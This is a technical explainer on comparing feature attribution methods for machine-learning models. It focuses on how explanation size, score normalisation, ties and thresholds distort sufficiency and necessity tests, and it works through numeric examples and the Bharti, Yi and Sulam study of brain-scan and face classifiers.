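# Comparing feature attribution methods across explanation sizes

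## Attribution scores, feature subsets and why size matters

Feature attribution methods explain individual outputs of a machine-learning model. A method takes a trained model, one input and one output of interest, such as the probability that a photograph shows a dog, and gives each feature of the input a number called an attribution score. The score represents how much that feature contributed to the output. A feature may be a pixel, a word or a column in a table of loan applications. For photographs, researchers usually display the scores as a heatmap over the picture.

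If the input x has d features and the model turns it into a number f(x), the explanation is a vector of d scores. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) applies the same idea to a language model's internal representations and weights instead of its input words.

Researchers have proposed dozens of such methods, which often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean the same order of importance, 0 no relation). *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) points out that no ground-truth scores exist to check explanations against. Researchers therefore usually test an explanation by changing the features it ranks highly, or all the others, and measuring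 how the output changes.

### Four kinds of method

Gradient methods use the slope of the output with respect to each feature. The best-known is Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. It averages each feature's slope along a straight line from an uninformative baseline, such as a black image, to the real input, then multiplies that average by the feature's total change between the two.

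Perturbation methods use only the model's inputs and outputs. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many copies of a text or image, deletes random words or greys out random patches in each, and records the model's output for each copy. It then fits a linear model to those outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original, and uses the coefficients as attribution scores.

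Activation methods use the values a network computes on the way to its answer. Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) takes the grids of activations in the last convolutional layer of an image network, weights each grid by how strongly it affects the score for the chosen class, adds the grids up, and sets negative totals to zero.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the model's output when that feature is added to the input, taken over all possible orders of adding the features one at a time. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the widely used SHAP methods on this definition, averaging over the possible values of features not yet added.

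A score of 0.3 means something different for each method. Integrated Gradients produces positive and negative scores that add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline. Shapley values also have a fixed total, which in SHAP is the difference between the output and the average output. LIME's scores are regression coefficients. The user limits how many can be nonzero (ten patches in one of the image examples by Ribeiro and colleagues), so most are exactly zero. Grad-CAM's scores are never negative and have no fixed total. They also lie on a coarse grid, with 14 by 14 cells for the whole image in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used. *NObSP* (2026) tests coarse maps like these by deleting whole regions, because pixel-by-pixel changes do not match their resolution.

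Two methods whose scores add up to the same total can still divide it differently among the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients credits the whole rise in output, from 0 to 1, to the first number, because it is the smaller one all along the straight line from baseline to input. The Shapley calculation gives each number half. The choice of baseline also affects the split. For the product of two numbers at (1, 1), Sarpong and Commey show that Integrated Gradients returns (½, ½) from a baseline of (0, 0) and (0, 1) from a baseline of (1, 0). Neither result is an error, since each describes the change in output from a different starting point.

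### From scores to subsets

Raw scores are therefore a poor basis for comparing methods, and they are also awkward to test directly. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 362 publications on the evaluation of explanations and sorted their measures into 41 groups. One group, drawn from 75 publications, consists of tests in which the experimenter alters features chosen by their scores. The experimenter must decide whether to keep or replace each feature, and a score of 0.3 does not by itself determine which.

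The remedy is to turn the scores into a subset S of the features. One common rule is to take the k features with the highest scores, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) do in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. Another is to rescale the scores to a common range and keep every feature that scores above a threshold. Subset sizes are easiest to compare as a share of all d features, |S|/d. Both rules select from the top of the same ranking, so the larger subsets contain the smaller ones.

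Searching directly for the best subset, without using scores, is rarely practical. With d features there are 2^d subsets, far too many to try for an image or even a long sentence. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) proved that unless P = NP, which few computer scientists expect, no fast algorithm can find the smallest subset that preserves a single prediction of a neural network with a required probability, or even guarantee a subset within any fixed factor of that size. Ranking the features by score leaves only one candidate subset of each size. These candidates may not be the best subsets, and the tests measure how good they are.

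### The keep test and the removal test

Most models cannot accept an input with holes in it. A classifier built for d numbers needs d numbers, so "removing" a feature in practice means putting some other value in its place. Bharti, Yi and Sulam (2024), in *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)*, write this down as a restricted prediction. Let R stand for the features outside S. Then

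f_S(x) = average of f(x_S, X_R)

where x_S are the real values of the features in S, and X_R are random values for the rest, which come from a reference distribution. In words: hold S fixed, fill in everything else many times over, and average the outputs.

The experimenter chooses the reference distribution. It can be a single fixed input, such as a black image or the average of the training data, or values from random training examples, or the output of a generative model that fills the gaps plausibly given what remains. These choices can give different answers for the same S. Filling in from unrelated examples and filling in plausibly agree, as Sarpong and Commey note, only when the features are independent of one another. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (2025) concludes that no single treatment of missing features can fully capture a model's internal behaviour. (Crude replacements can also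 produce inputs unlike anything in the training data, a separate worry.)

With nothing held fixed, the restricted prediction becomes the baseline prediction, f_∅(x), which is the model's average output when it has no real information about the input. Two measures follow, here with plain absolute differences:

sufficiency gap of S = |f(x) − f_S(x)|

necessity gap of S = |f_R(x) − f_∅(x)|

The sufficiency gap is how far the output moves from the original when we keep S and replace the rest (the keep test). The necessity gap is how far the output still is from the baseline when we replace S and keep the rest (the removal test). Smaller is better for both gaps. A small sufficiency gap means that S is enough to reproduce the original output, and a small necessity gap means that without S the model does no better than with no information.

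A feature can have a sufficiency gap of 0 and a necessity gap of 1, or the reverse. Suppose a model outputs 1 if either of two features is present and 0 otherwise, as a dog detector might for a photograph with two dogs. Both features are present in the input, and the reference value is "absent". Keeping only the first feature leaves the output at 1, so its sufficiency gap is 0. Removing it also leaves the output at 1, because the second feature is still present. The baseline output is 0, so the necessity gap is 1, the largest possible value. If the model instead outputs 1 only when both features are present, keeping only the first feature gives 0, a sufficiency gap of 1. Removing it lowers the output to the baseline, so the necessity gap is 0.

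When the replacement values do not depend on which features stay, the two gaps can differ only if features interact. If a model just adds up separate contributions from its features, the gaps are equal for every subset. Real models have many interactions, so one method can score better than another on one test and worse on the other. Shanklin and colleagues prove that the versions of the two tests common in language research can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

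Researchers in different fields run these tests under different names. A circuit, listed in the last row of the table, is a subset of a network's internal components that carries out one task.

| Field | Keep test | Removal test |
|---|---|---|
| General theory | sufficiency | necessity |
| Logic-based explanation | sufficient reason | contrastive reason |
| Text | sufficiency | comprehensiveness |
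| Images | insertion | deletion |
| Tabular data | prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU) | prediction gap on important features (PGI) |
| Graphs | Fidelity− | Fidelity+ |
| Language-model circuits | circuit faithfulness | — |

The names of these measures hide some differences in how they are calculated. Comprehensiveness measures how far the output falls from the original when S is removed, so a large value is good. The necessity gap measures how much further the output would have to fall to reach the baseline, so a small value is good. When the output with S removed lies between the baseline and the original, the two add up to f(x) − f_∅(x), so a high value of one means a low value of the other. Insertion and deletion use a series of subsets. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) defines each as the area under the curve produced by adding or deleting features in order of importance. The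 area should be high for insertion and low for deletion. "Faithfulness" is the most confusing term because it has two meanings. In most of the literature, it means how well an explanation reflects what the model uses, which is the general property all these tests try to measure. In circuit research, it is also the name of one particular test.

### Why the sizes have to match

If S is the whole input, no features are replaced, so f_S(x) equals f(x) and the sufficiency gap is zero. The set R of remaining features is empty, so f_R(x) is the baseline prediction and the necessity gap is also zero. This holds for any model and any attribution method, including one that assigns scores at random. An explanation that includes every feature therefore gets a perfect score on both tests without showing which features matter.

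At the other extreme, when S is empty, the sufficiency and necessity gaps both equal |f(x) − f_∅(x)|, again whatever the method. Methods can therefore differ only at the sizes in between.

Comparing explanations of different sizes can make the worse method look better. Take a model that adds up four features with weights 4, 3, 2 and 1. Every feature equals 1 in the input and 0 in the reference, so the output is 10 and the baseline is 0. Method A ranks the features correctly but presents only the first, leaving a gap of 6. Method B ranks them in reverse order but presents three, with weights 1, 2 and 3, leaving a gap of only 4. When both methods present the same number of features, B has the larger gap, at 9 against 6 with one feature, 7 against 3 with two, and 4 against 1 with three.

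The same drift with size appears in real measurements. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) ranks learned concepts by their importance to an image classifier and keeps or removes the top k. Both the keep score and the removal score improve as k grows. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) treats the trend as inherent in the two measures when a growing share of the words in a text are masked. A better score may therefore result from a better ranking or simply from selecting more features.

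One way to deal with this is to equalise the sizes before testing. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024) compares explanations made of single tokens (words or pieces of words), interacting pairs of tokens, and interacting spans of text. The top k spans usually contain more tokens than the top k single tokens, which would give the span methods an advantage, so the paper adds items from the other two types until every method changes the same number of distinct tokens. It also includes a baseline that picks the same average number of tokens at random, which shows how much of a score comes from size alone. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses the same procedure.

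Matching at one size still leaves a difficulty, because the gaps may not shrink steadily as the subset grows. For example, when a sentiment classifier reads "fun, not dull", the word "fun" alone may be enough for a positive verdict. Adding "dull" may well make the verdict doubtful, and then adding "not" restores it. Bharti and colleagues call a subset "super sufficient" if it stays sufficient no matter which features are added, which ordinary sufficiency does not guarantee.

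Bassan and colleagues show formally that, for a single input, the probability that the prediction stays the same when the features in S are held fixed can fall as S grows. Averaged over all inputs, this probability never falls, but that result assumes the same subset for every input. Attribution methods choose a new subset for each input, so averaging their results over a test set does not guarantee a curve without dips.

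Features with opposite effects can cause the reversals even without interacting. Suppose a model adds up three features that contribute +3, +3 and −3, so its output is 3 against a baseline of 0. If the features are added in order of their signed scores, both gaps are 3, 0, 3 and 0 at sizes zero to three. The explanation would therefore look perfect at one feature but no better than an empty list at two.

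## From scores to a size curve, step by step

The gap can shrink at one size and grow again at the next, so researchers run the test at many sizes and plot the gap against relative size. This plot is the method's size curve.

### The procedure

The experimenter needs a trained model, a set of test inputs and a rule for replacing missing features, and keeps all of these the same for every method. The steps for one method are:

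1. Compute the attribution scores for one input.
2. Decide what to do with negative scores: keep the signs, take absolute values, or discard the negative scores.
3. Normalise the scores to the range 0 to 1. One way is to divide by the highest score. Another is min-max scaling, which subtracts the lowest score and divides by the distance between the lowest and the highest.
4. Choose a threshold t, and let S(t) be the set of features whose normalised score is at least t.
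5. Record the relative size, |S(t)|/d.
6. Run the keep test or the removal test on S(t) and record the gap.
7. Lower t and repeat steps 4 to 6 until S(t) contains every feature.
8. Do the same for the other inputs, average the gaps, and plot the averages against relative size.

Both tests can use the same list of subsets, because swapping the ones and zeros that mark a subset gives the mask of everything outside it. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) calls these ones and zeros a hard mask. Running the model takes most of the compute. With 100 images, 20 sizes and 50 random fillings of the missing pixels, a single method needs 100,000 runs.

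*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani et al., 2024) describes an explainer as a pair of functions. The score function gives each part of the input a non-negative importance score. The mask function turns those scores into ones and zeros, either by fixing the explanation size or by applying a threshold. Researchers who compare attribution methods usually want to know which score function is better, but the result may depend on the mask function instead.

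### Why the size curve depends only on the ranking

Lowering the threshold never removes a feature, so the subsets are nested. If t > u, every feature in S(t) has a score of at least t, which is above u, so it also belongs to S(u).

Now rescale the scores with a strictly increasing function g, so that a feature with score s gets the new score g(s). Both kinds of normalisation in step 3 are functions of this kind (provided that the highest score is positive and the scores are not all equal). Suppose S(t) is not empty, and let m be the lowest score in it. S(t) then consists of exactly those features with

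s ≥ m

and, because g is strictly increasing, these are exactly the features with

g(s) ≥ g(m).

So the threshold g(m) on the new scale selects the same subset as t did on the old one. The same argument with the inverse of g shows that every subset selected by a threshold on the new scale is also selected by one on the old scale. Rescaling therefore changes which threshold yields each subset, but not the family of subsets.

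The size of a subset and its gap depend only on which features it contains, so two methods with the same ranking have the same size curve even if their scores differ. In a plot of the gap against t, however, any rescaling of the scores moves the points horizontally.

The result holds only if all features of an input go through the same function g. *Zorro* (2021), a paper on graph explanations, discusses methods that score the nodes of a graph and the properties of those nodes in separate masks. If an experimenter normalises the two masks separately and then pools them, the order of the pooled list depends on the scales of the two masks.

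The test must also use hard masks. *PowerGraph* (2024), a benchmark built on power grids, describes a soft alternative that keeps the top k% of the scores as weights and sets the rest to zero. With soft masks, two methods with the same ranking can produce different curves because the model receives different inputs.

If only the order matters, a method doesn't need scores. *Where Not to Learn* (2026) defines an attribution as an ordering of image regions, with the first r regions forming the subset of size r. The best ordering has the highest total quality over all sizes, and the paper approximates it by greedy search. *Greedy PIG* (2023) likewise defines the quality of a ranking as the area under its size curve.

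### Ten features and four methods

Suppose a model adds up the contributions of ten features to get an output of 1, and its baseline output is 0. Methods A and B both rank the features correctly but spread their scores very differently. The sufficiency and necessity gaps are equal because the model is additive, so one column shows both.

| Feature | Contribution | Score from A | Score from B | Gap when keeping this feature and all above it |
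|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| 7 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| 8 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| 9 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0 |

At t = 0.5, A keeps one feature and has a gap of 0.60, while B keeps five and has a gap of 0.10. B looks six times better, even though A and B have identical rankings and size curves.

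Averaging over several thresholds does not help:

| t | Features kept by A | Gap for A | Features kept by B | Gap for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 0.15 | 9 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 0.25 | 8 | 0.01 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 0.40 | 7 | 0.03 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.60 | 6 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.60 | 5 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 | 5 | 0.10 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.60 | 5 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.60 | 5 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.60 | 3 | 0.25 |
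| Mean | 1.7 | 0.49 | 5.9 | 0.08 |

B's average is lower because its subsets are larger at every threshold. Even switching between two standard normalisations can change the gap. The example divides each score by the highest score. Min-max scaling would lower A's score for feature 2 from 0.30 to 0.293, so at t = 0.3 A would keep one feature instead of two, and its gap would rise from 0.40 to 0.60.

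Method C wrongly puts feature 3 first, followed by features 1 and 2, and ranks the rest correctly. Its gap is 0.85 at size one, compared with 0.60 for A and B, and 0.45 at size two, compared with 0.40. From size three on, all the curves coincide. The size curve thus shows that C's ranking is worse than the other two, and at which sizes.

Comparing by threshold can reverse this result. If C has the same ten score values as B, assigned in C's order, it keeps five features at t = 0.5 and has a gap of 0.10, compared with 0.60 for A. C's average gap over the nine thresholds is 0.08, the same as B's, because every threshold keeps at least three features. C therefore beats A by a wide margin, even though A's ranking is at least as good at every size.

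Differences in scale this large occur in practice. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (2019) compares explanations of one malicious Android app after scaling the scores to the range −1 to 1. A cut-off of 0.2 leaves 14 features for layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output backwards through the network, and 2,048 for LEMNA, which fits a mixture of linear models to altered inputs. *Zorro* reports a similar problem with a rule that normalises scores and keeps everything above 0.01. The explanation sizes vary with the distribution of the scores, which makes the quality measures harder to compare.

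The security paper also plots size against threshold. For each value r, it computes the share of features with scores between −r and r, which it calls the "mass around zero". Ignoring signs, one minus this share is the relative size at threshold r, except for scores exactly at the cut-off. *False Sense of Security* (2023), which examines classifiers for computer-generated domain names, uses the area under such a curve as a single measure of sparsity.

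A feature with a normalised score of 0.3 is in the subset for 30% of the thresholds between 0 and 1. The average relative size over all thresholds is therefore the mean score, and the sparsity measure is one minus that mean, apart from rounding in the histogram. This measure is 0.816 for A and 0.445 for B. The difference matters to an analyst who plans to read everything above a cut-off, but it doesn't indicate which ranking is better.

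### What a ranking leaves out

A reader may still care that A's and B's scores differ. *Interpreting Interpretations* (Wang, Mardziel and colleagues, 2020) separates tests of ordering from tests of proportionality. Its example is the model 2x₁ + x₂ with both inputs equal to 1. Any method that scores x₁ above x₂ passes a test of ordering, even if it gives x₁ a hundred times the score of x₂ when the proportional ratio would be two to one.

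The proportionality test removes features from the top of the ranking until the removed features account for a given share of the total score, and separately removes features from the bottom until they account for the same share. If the scores are proportional to the effects, the two outputs should match. Repeating this for all shares from 0 to 1 gives two curves, and the test measures the area between them.

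On the ten features, A's scores are closer to proportional than B's. Feature 1 holds 54% of A's total score and the other nine hold 46%, so if the scores were proportional, removing either group would lower the output by about the same amount. Removing feature 1 lowers it by 0.40, and removing the other nine lowers it by 0.60. B's total splits most evenly between features 1 to 3, which hold 51%, and the other seven. Removing the top three lowers the output by 0.75, and removing the rest lowers it by only 0.25.

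Wang and colleagues ran both kinds of test on 9,600 ImageNet photographs with the network VGG16. Grad-CAM did relatively well at ordering features by sufficiency but poorly on the proportionality test for sufficiency. No method was best on every measure.

A test can also use the score values at a fixed size. Sensitivity-n, which Gevaert and colleagues describe, draws random subsets of n features, removes each subset in turn, and correlates the drop in output with the sum of the removed scores. A version for images removes segments instead of pixels and draws 100 random subsets. Because every subset has n features, min-max scaling changes all the sums in the same linear way and leaves the correlation unchanged. Taking the square root or logarithm of the scores would change the correlation, although neither changes the ranking.

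Redundant features cause a different loss. If either of two features is enough to produce the output, a ranking that does well at small sizes will place one early and may place the other late. *Greedy PIG* acknowledges that its definition does not suit a user who wants scores for all the features, since redundant features should then receive equal scores.

### Negative scores

The absolute value is not a strictly increasing function, so taking it can change the ranking and therefore the size curve. The effect can be large because, as *Greedy PIG* notes, some scores are almost always negative and may be larger in magnitude than the positive ones.

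In this example, three features have contributions of +5, −4 and +2, the baseline is 0, the full output is 3, and the scores equal the contributions. In signed order, the features enter as +5, +2, −4, and the output goes from 5 to 7 to 3. In absolute order, they enter as +5, −4, +2, and the output goes from 5 to 1 to 3. At size two, the gap to the full output is 4 for the signed order and 2 for the absolute order.

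An insertion test gives the opposite result because it counts a high output as good, and 7 is higher than 1. Signed scores are suited to finding the features that support a class, and absolute scores to finding the features the model uses at all, which is closer to what the gaps measure. The experimenter should make the same choice for every method, or at least report which methods don't allow one, such as Grad-CAM, which has no negative scores.

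Discarding negative scores limits the sizes a method can reach. The ordering test for necessity in Wang and colleagues' paper removes only features with positive scores and averages the output over those steps, so the range of sizes depends on the method. For example, two methods might both rank the ten features correctly, but one gives positive scores only to features 1 and 2, while the other gives them to features 1 to 9. The first method's outputs are 1, 0.60 and 0.40, with a mean of 0.67. The second method's mean over ten steps is 0.26. Lower is better on this test, so the second method appears much better even though both rankings are correct.

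### Ties and clipping

A threshold cannot separate features with equal scores, so they enter the subset together and the sizes in between cannot be reached. The number of different non-empty subsets equals the number of distinct scores, which may be much smaller than d.

LIME often gives pixels tied scores because all the pixels in a patch share one score and most scores are zero. Aksoy (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, measured how much the subsets from seven methods overlapped with marked skin lesions. LIME's average overlap was 0.1565 at thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Aksoy attributes this to the patches. The identical averages suggest that all three thresholds selected the same pixels.

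File formats cause ties too. *Less is More* (2024) stores its attribution maps as 8-bit integers, which have only 256 possible values, so many of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 by 224 image must tie. In an extreme case of ties, the security paper found that SHAP gave every feature of a harmless Android app a score of zero. Such scores define no subsets between the empty one and the full one, and min-max scaling would divide zero by zero.

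Clipping creates ties among the highest scores, where ties are most harmful because they remove the smallest explanation sizes. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* sets the top 1% of nonzero scores to 1, so no nonempty subset smaller than that 1% is available. In the ten-feature example, suppose the experimenter raises every score of 0.80 or more to 1. B and C then both have a five-way tie at the top, which removes sizes one to four, including the only two sizes at which B and C differ.

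One solution to tied scores is to plot only the attainable sizes. Another is to break ties at random and average over several random orders. In an additive model with non-negative contributions, the average falls on the straight line between the two attainable sizes. If features interact, the average may fall off that line, so interpolation cannot replace running the test. Breaking ties by position in the file works poorly for images, because tied pixels near the top left would always enter first.

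### Choosing thresholds and averaging over inputs

Evenly spaced thresholds produce unevenly spaced explanation sizes. Six of A's nine thresholds keep the same single feature, and none keeps more than four. B's nine thresholds give six different sizes, all with at least three features. A's curve would therefore lack data for large explanations, and B's for small ones.

Quantile thresholds solve this problem. To keep 20% of the features, the experimenter sets t at the 80th percentile of each explanation's scores. If there are no ties, this keeps the top k features. A threshold computed over a whole dataset does not solve the problem, because some inputs may have many scores above it and others none.

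*ADAG* (2026) compares two cut-off rules for a related task, highlighting important words in examples that a language model then uses to write a description. The quantile rule lowers the cut-off until each description has at least k different highlighted strings, while the dataset-wide rule uses the k-th highest score in the whole dataset. The quantile rule with k = 1 gave the best descriptions. This shows that the cut-off rule alone can affect a result, although the comparison tested the usefulness of the highlights rather than the quality of the ranking.

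When inputs differ in length, explanations of the same relative size contain different numbers of features. Ten per cent of a graph with 20 nodes is two nodes, while ten per cent of a graph with 2,000 nodes is 200. *Zorro* warns that the choice of rule can bias a comparison in such cases. Dembinsky and colleagues also list papers that measure size by the entropy of the scores or the number of bytes in the compressed explanation. These measures depend on the score values as well as the number of features in the explanation.

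Averaging over inputs can bring back the problem of scale. Suppose a method gives one input scores like A's and another input scores like B's, and both inputs have the contributions in the table. At t = 0.5, the subsets have one and five features. Their average size is three, and their average gap is 0.35. If each subset had three features, the average gap would be 0.25. The method does 0.10 worse only because the scale of its scores varies between inputs.

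The opposite can also happen. Suppose one input depends on one feature that contributes 1, and another depends on five features that contribute 0.2 each. Keeping three features for each input leaves gaps of 0 and 0.4, which average 0.2. A method that scores every relevant feature 1 and every other feature 0 would, at t = 0.5, keep one feature for the first input and five for the second. The average size is still three, but both gaps are zero.

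Using the same explanation size for every input tests how well a method ranks features within each input. Using the same score threshold for every input also tests whether scores are comparable between inputs. Zheng and colleagues' ideal limits only the average size, so some explanations can be larger when necessary.

The question of how to average also arises for ROC curves, which plot a classifier's true positives against its false positives as a threshold changes. *On Averaging ROC Curves* argues that the right way to average depends on whether all the classifiers will use the same threshold. By analogy, we would average at equal threshold t for an app that highlights every word scoring above 0.5, and at equal size to compare rankings.

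### Ways to report the result

The full curve contains the most information, but a study with many methods and datasets needs a shorter summary. An additional method, D, shows what each summary loses. It ranks the ten features correctly except that it puts feature 2 in fifth place. Its gaps at sizes one to five are 0.60, 0.45, 0.35, 0.30 and 0.10.

| Summary | A and B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap at one feature | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
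| Gap at three features | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Area under the size curve | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Best value at any size | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Features needed for a gap of at most 0.20 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

**One size.** A result at a single size is easy to understand and suits a user who will always see the same number of features, such as three. However, it may not hold at other sizes. For example, D is better than C at one feature and worse at three. *PowerGraph* says there is no such thing as a "good" explanation size, so anyone who reports only one size needs a reason for choosing it.

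The **area under the curve** uses every size, and random orders of the ten features would average 0.50. But C and D have the same area, even though C gets the top feature wrong and D misplaces a feature further down. An ordinary area also gives a subset of 90% of the features as much weight as one of 10%, which few readers would want. Dembinsky and colleagues mention a variant that gives more weight to early steps. If size k has weight 1/k, D ranks above C. The same choice of weights arises in benchmarks for language-model circuits.

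An area over thresholds is a different quantity, though papers may use the same name for it. It depends on the scale of the scores, as the averages of 0.49 and 0.08 for A and B showed.

The **best value** makes sense only for a measure that gets worse when the subset is too large, such as overlap with a region that an expert has marked. The lowest gap is useless because every method reaches zero once it includes all the features. *Less is More* uses the best overlap and chooses the threshold for each method on held-out images. Otherwise, each method would get the threshold that happened to suit the test images.

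**Size at a target.** The experimenter can also fix the gap and report how many features each method needs to reach it. Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026) do this for graphs in *Measuring What Matters*. They remove edges in order of score and count how many it takes to change the prediction, up to a maximum of 100. The count is easy to picture, but it depends on the target. For a gap of at most 0.20, C needs four features and D needs five. For a gap of at most 0.60, C needs two and D needs one. If the gap shrinks and then grows again, the experimenter must also say whether the first success counts or the gap has to stay at or below the target from then on.

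Nerini and colleagues also measure the share of removal steps at which the model's output is lower than it would be after the same number of random removals. This guards against mistaking the effect of size for the effect of a good ranking. However, the measure ignores how large each difference is. A, B and C all beat the average random order at every size from one to nine, but at size one C leads by only 0.05, while A and B lead by 0.30. Counting also stops when the prediction changes, so a ranking that changes it after three removals is scored on three sizes, while one that needs 80 removals is scored on 80.

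## Brain scans and smiling faces: sufficiency, necessity and size at every threshold

A single summary loses information. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)*, by Bharti, Yi and Sulam, instead reports the sufficiency gap, the necessity gap and the subset size across the range of thresholds for two image classifiers, one for brain scans and one for faces. Both are ResNet18 networks, a fairly small convolutional design with 18 layers.

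The researchers compared four standard attribution methods with masks that they optimised directly for a small sufficiency gap, a small necessity gap, or both. The first method is Integrated Gradients. The second, GradientSHAP, averages gradients at random points between the image and randomly chosen baselines. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the coarse Grad-CAM map by a finer, gradient-based one. The fourth, h-Shap, computes Shapley values for large regions of the image and then divides the important regions into smaller ones.

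### Normalising by the top 1%

Take all the nonzero scores that a method gives to one image, and let c be the smallest score in the top 1% of them. A pixel with score s then gets the normalised score

min(s/c, 1)

so the whole top 1% gets a score of 1, and every other pixel gets its score as a fraction of c. The threshold t runs from 0 to 1 as usual. (Signed scores need absolute values or a cut at zero first.)

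The rule keeps outliers from distorting the comparison. Suppose one pixel scores 50, a moderately important pixel scores 1, and c is 2. Dividing by the highest score would give the moderate pixel 0.02, so almost the whole range of t would cover only a handful of extreme pixels. Dividing by c gives the moderate pixel 0.5.

The drawback is that any clipping leaves the highest-scoring pixels tied. The masks for the brain scans are 512 by 512 pixels, or 262,144 in total. If a method gives every pixel a positive score, about 2,600 pixels remain even at t = 1.

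This minimum also differs between methods, because the 1% is taken only from the nonzero scores. A method that gives 95% of the pixels a score of zero can produce an explanation as small as about 130 pixels. At t = 1, the first method's explanation would therefore contain 20 times as many pixels as the second's. At lower thresholds, the sizes still depend on how each method spreads its scores, as in the ten-feature example.

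### Reading three logarithms together

At each threshold, Bharti and colleagues report the average over the test images of three quantities:

−log(sufficiency gap), −log(necessity gap) and −log(size)

The minus sign makes high values good in all three cases. With natural logarithms, a gap of 0.1 becomes 2.3 and a gap of 0.01 becomes 4.6. Halving a gap or a subset always adds 0.69. None of the three values means much alone, but certain combinations are informative:

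| −log(sufficiency gap) | −log(necessity gap) | −log(size) | What the subset is like |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | Small, enough for the output, and the model cannot do without it |
| High | Low | High | Small and enough, but other pixels can do the same job |
| Low | High | High | Small and indispensable, but not enough without other pixels |
| High | High | Low | Good on both tests, perhaps only because it is large |

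Averaging logarithms can rank methods differently from averaging gaps. Suppose one method has gaps of 0.5 and 0.0001 on two images, while another has 0.05 on both. The first method's average gap is five times as large (0.25 against 0.05), but its average −log value is better (4.95 against 3.00) because the near-perfect image raises the average so much. A method can therefore score well on this measure while failing badly on some images.

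The measure also has no upper limit, because a subset that contains the whole image has gaps of zero, and −log(0) is infinite. A plot therefore has to start just above t = 0 or cap the values.

### One objective for both tests

To produce masks that pass both tests, the paper combines the two gaps into one:

unified gap of S = α × sufficiency gap + (1 − α) × necessity gap

The weight α lies between 0 and 1, and the aim is to find the subset of at most τ features with the smallest unified gap. Setting α = 1 leaves only the keep test, and setting α = 0 leaves only the removal test.

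If the unified gap equals ε, the sufficiency gap is at most ε/α and the necessity gap is at most ε/(1 − α). This is because neither gap can be negative, so neither α times the sufficiency gap nor (1 − α) times the necessity gap can exceed their sum, ε. With ε = 0.05 and α = 0.5, both gaps are at most 0.10. With α = 0.9, the sufficiency gap is at most 0.056, but the necessity gap could be as large as 0.5, a very weak bound for a probability.

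The paper's main theorem concerns how large a subset must be to pass both tests. It starts from one subset that is super sufficient to within ε and another that is necessary to within ε and likewise stays so whichever features we add. It also requires ε to be less than half the distance between the model's output and its baseline output.

Under these conditions, the two subsets share at least one feature. If they did not, the sufficient subset would lie entirely outside the necessary one. Keeping all the features outside the necessary subset would then reproduce the output to within ε, because a super sufficient subset stays sufficient when features are added. But keeping only those features is also the removal test for the necessary subset, so the result would also have to be within ε of the baseline. This is impossible because the output and the baseline are more than 2ε apart.

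Merging the two subsets gives a set that passes both tests, so its unified gap is at most ε for any α. The merged set is at least as large as the larger subset and, because the two overlap, smaller than the sum of their sizes. For example, a sufficient set of 500 pixels and a necessary set of 800 give a merged set of between 800 and 1,299 pixels. If the necessary set contains the sufficient one, the merged set is the necessary set.

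The theorem guarantees that a set of this size exists, but a smaller one may also exist, since either starting set may include unnecessary pixels. The conditions are also hard to verify. One keep test shows whether a subset is sufficient, but confirming that it is super sufficient requires testing every larger subset that contains it. A model that processes "fun, not dull" as described earlier would violate the condition.

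A second result connects the unified gap to Shapley values. In this result, S and the remaining features are the only two players in a game, and the payoff for keeping a set of features is minus its sufficiency gap. The Shapley value of S is at least the distance between output and baseline, minus the unified gap at α = 0.5. With an output of 1, a baseline of 0 and a unified gap of 0.05, the Shapley value of S is at least 0.95 out of a total of 1. This bound applies to S as a single block and does not give the Shapley values of the pixels inside it.

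### How the best subset changes with size

Bharti and colleagues first studied the objective on tabular data with ten features, which have only 1,024 subsets. They solved it for 100 inputs with size limits of three, six and nine, raised α from 0 to 1, and measured how far the best subset moved from the purely necessary one.

In a linear regression on simulated data, the best subset of up to three features changed steadily as α, the weight on sufficiency, increased. With a limit of six, it changed quickly at first and then more slowly. With a limit of nine, it hardly changed until α passed 0.8, and then changed sharply.

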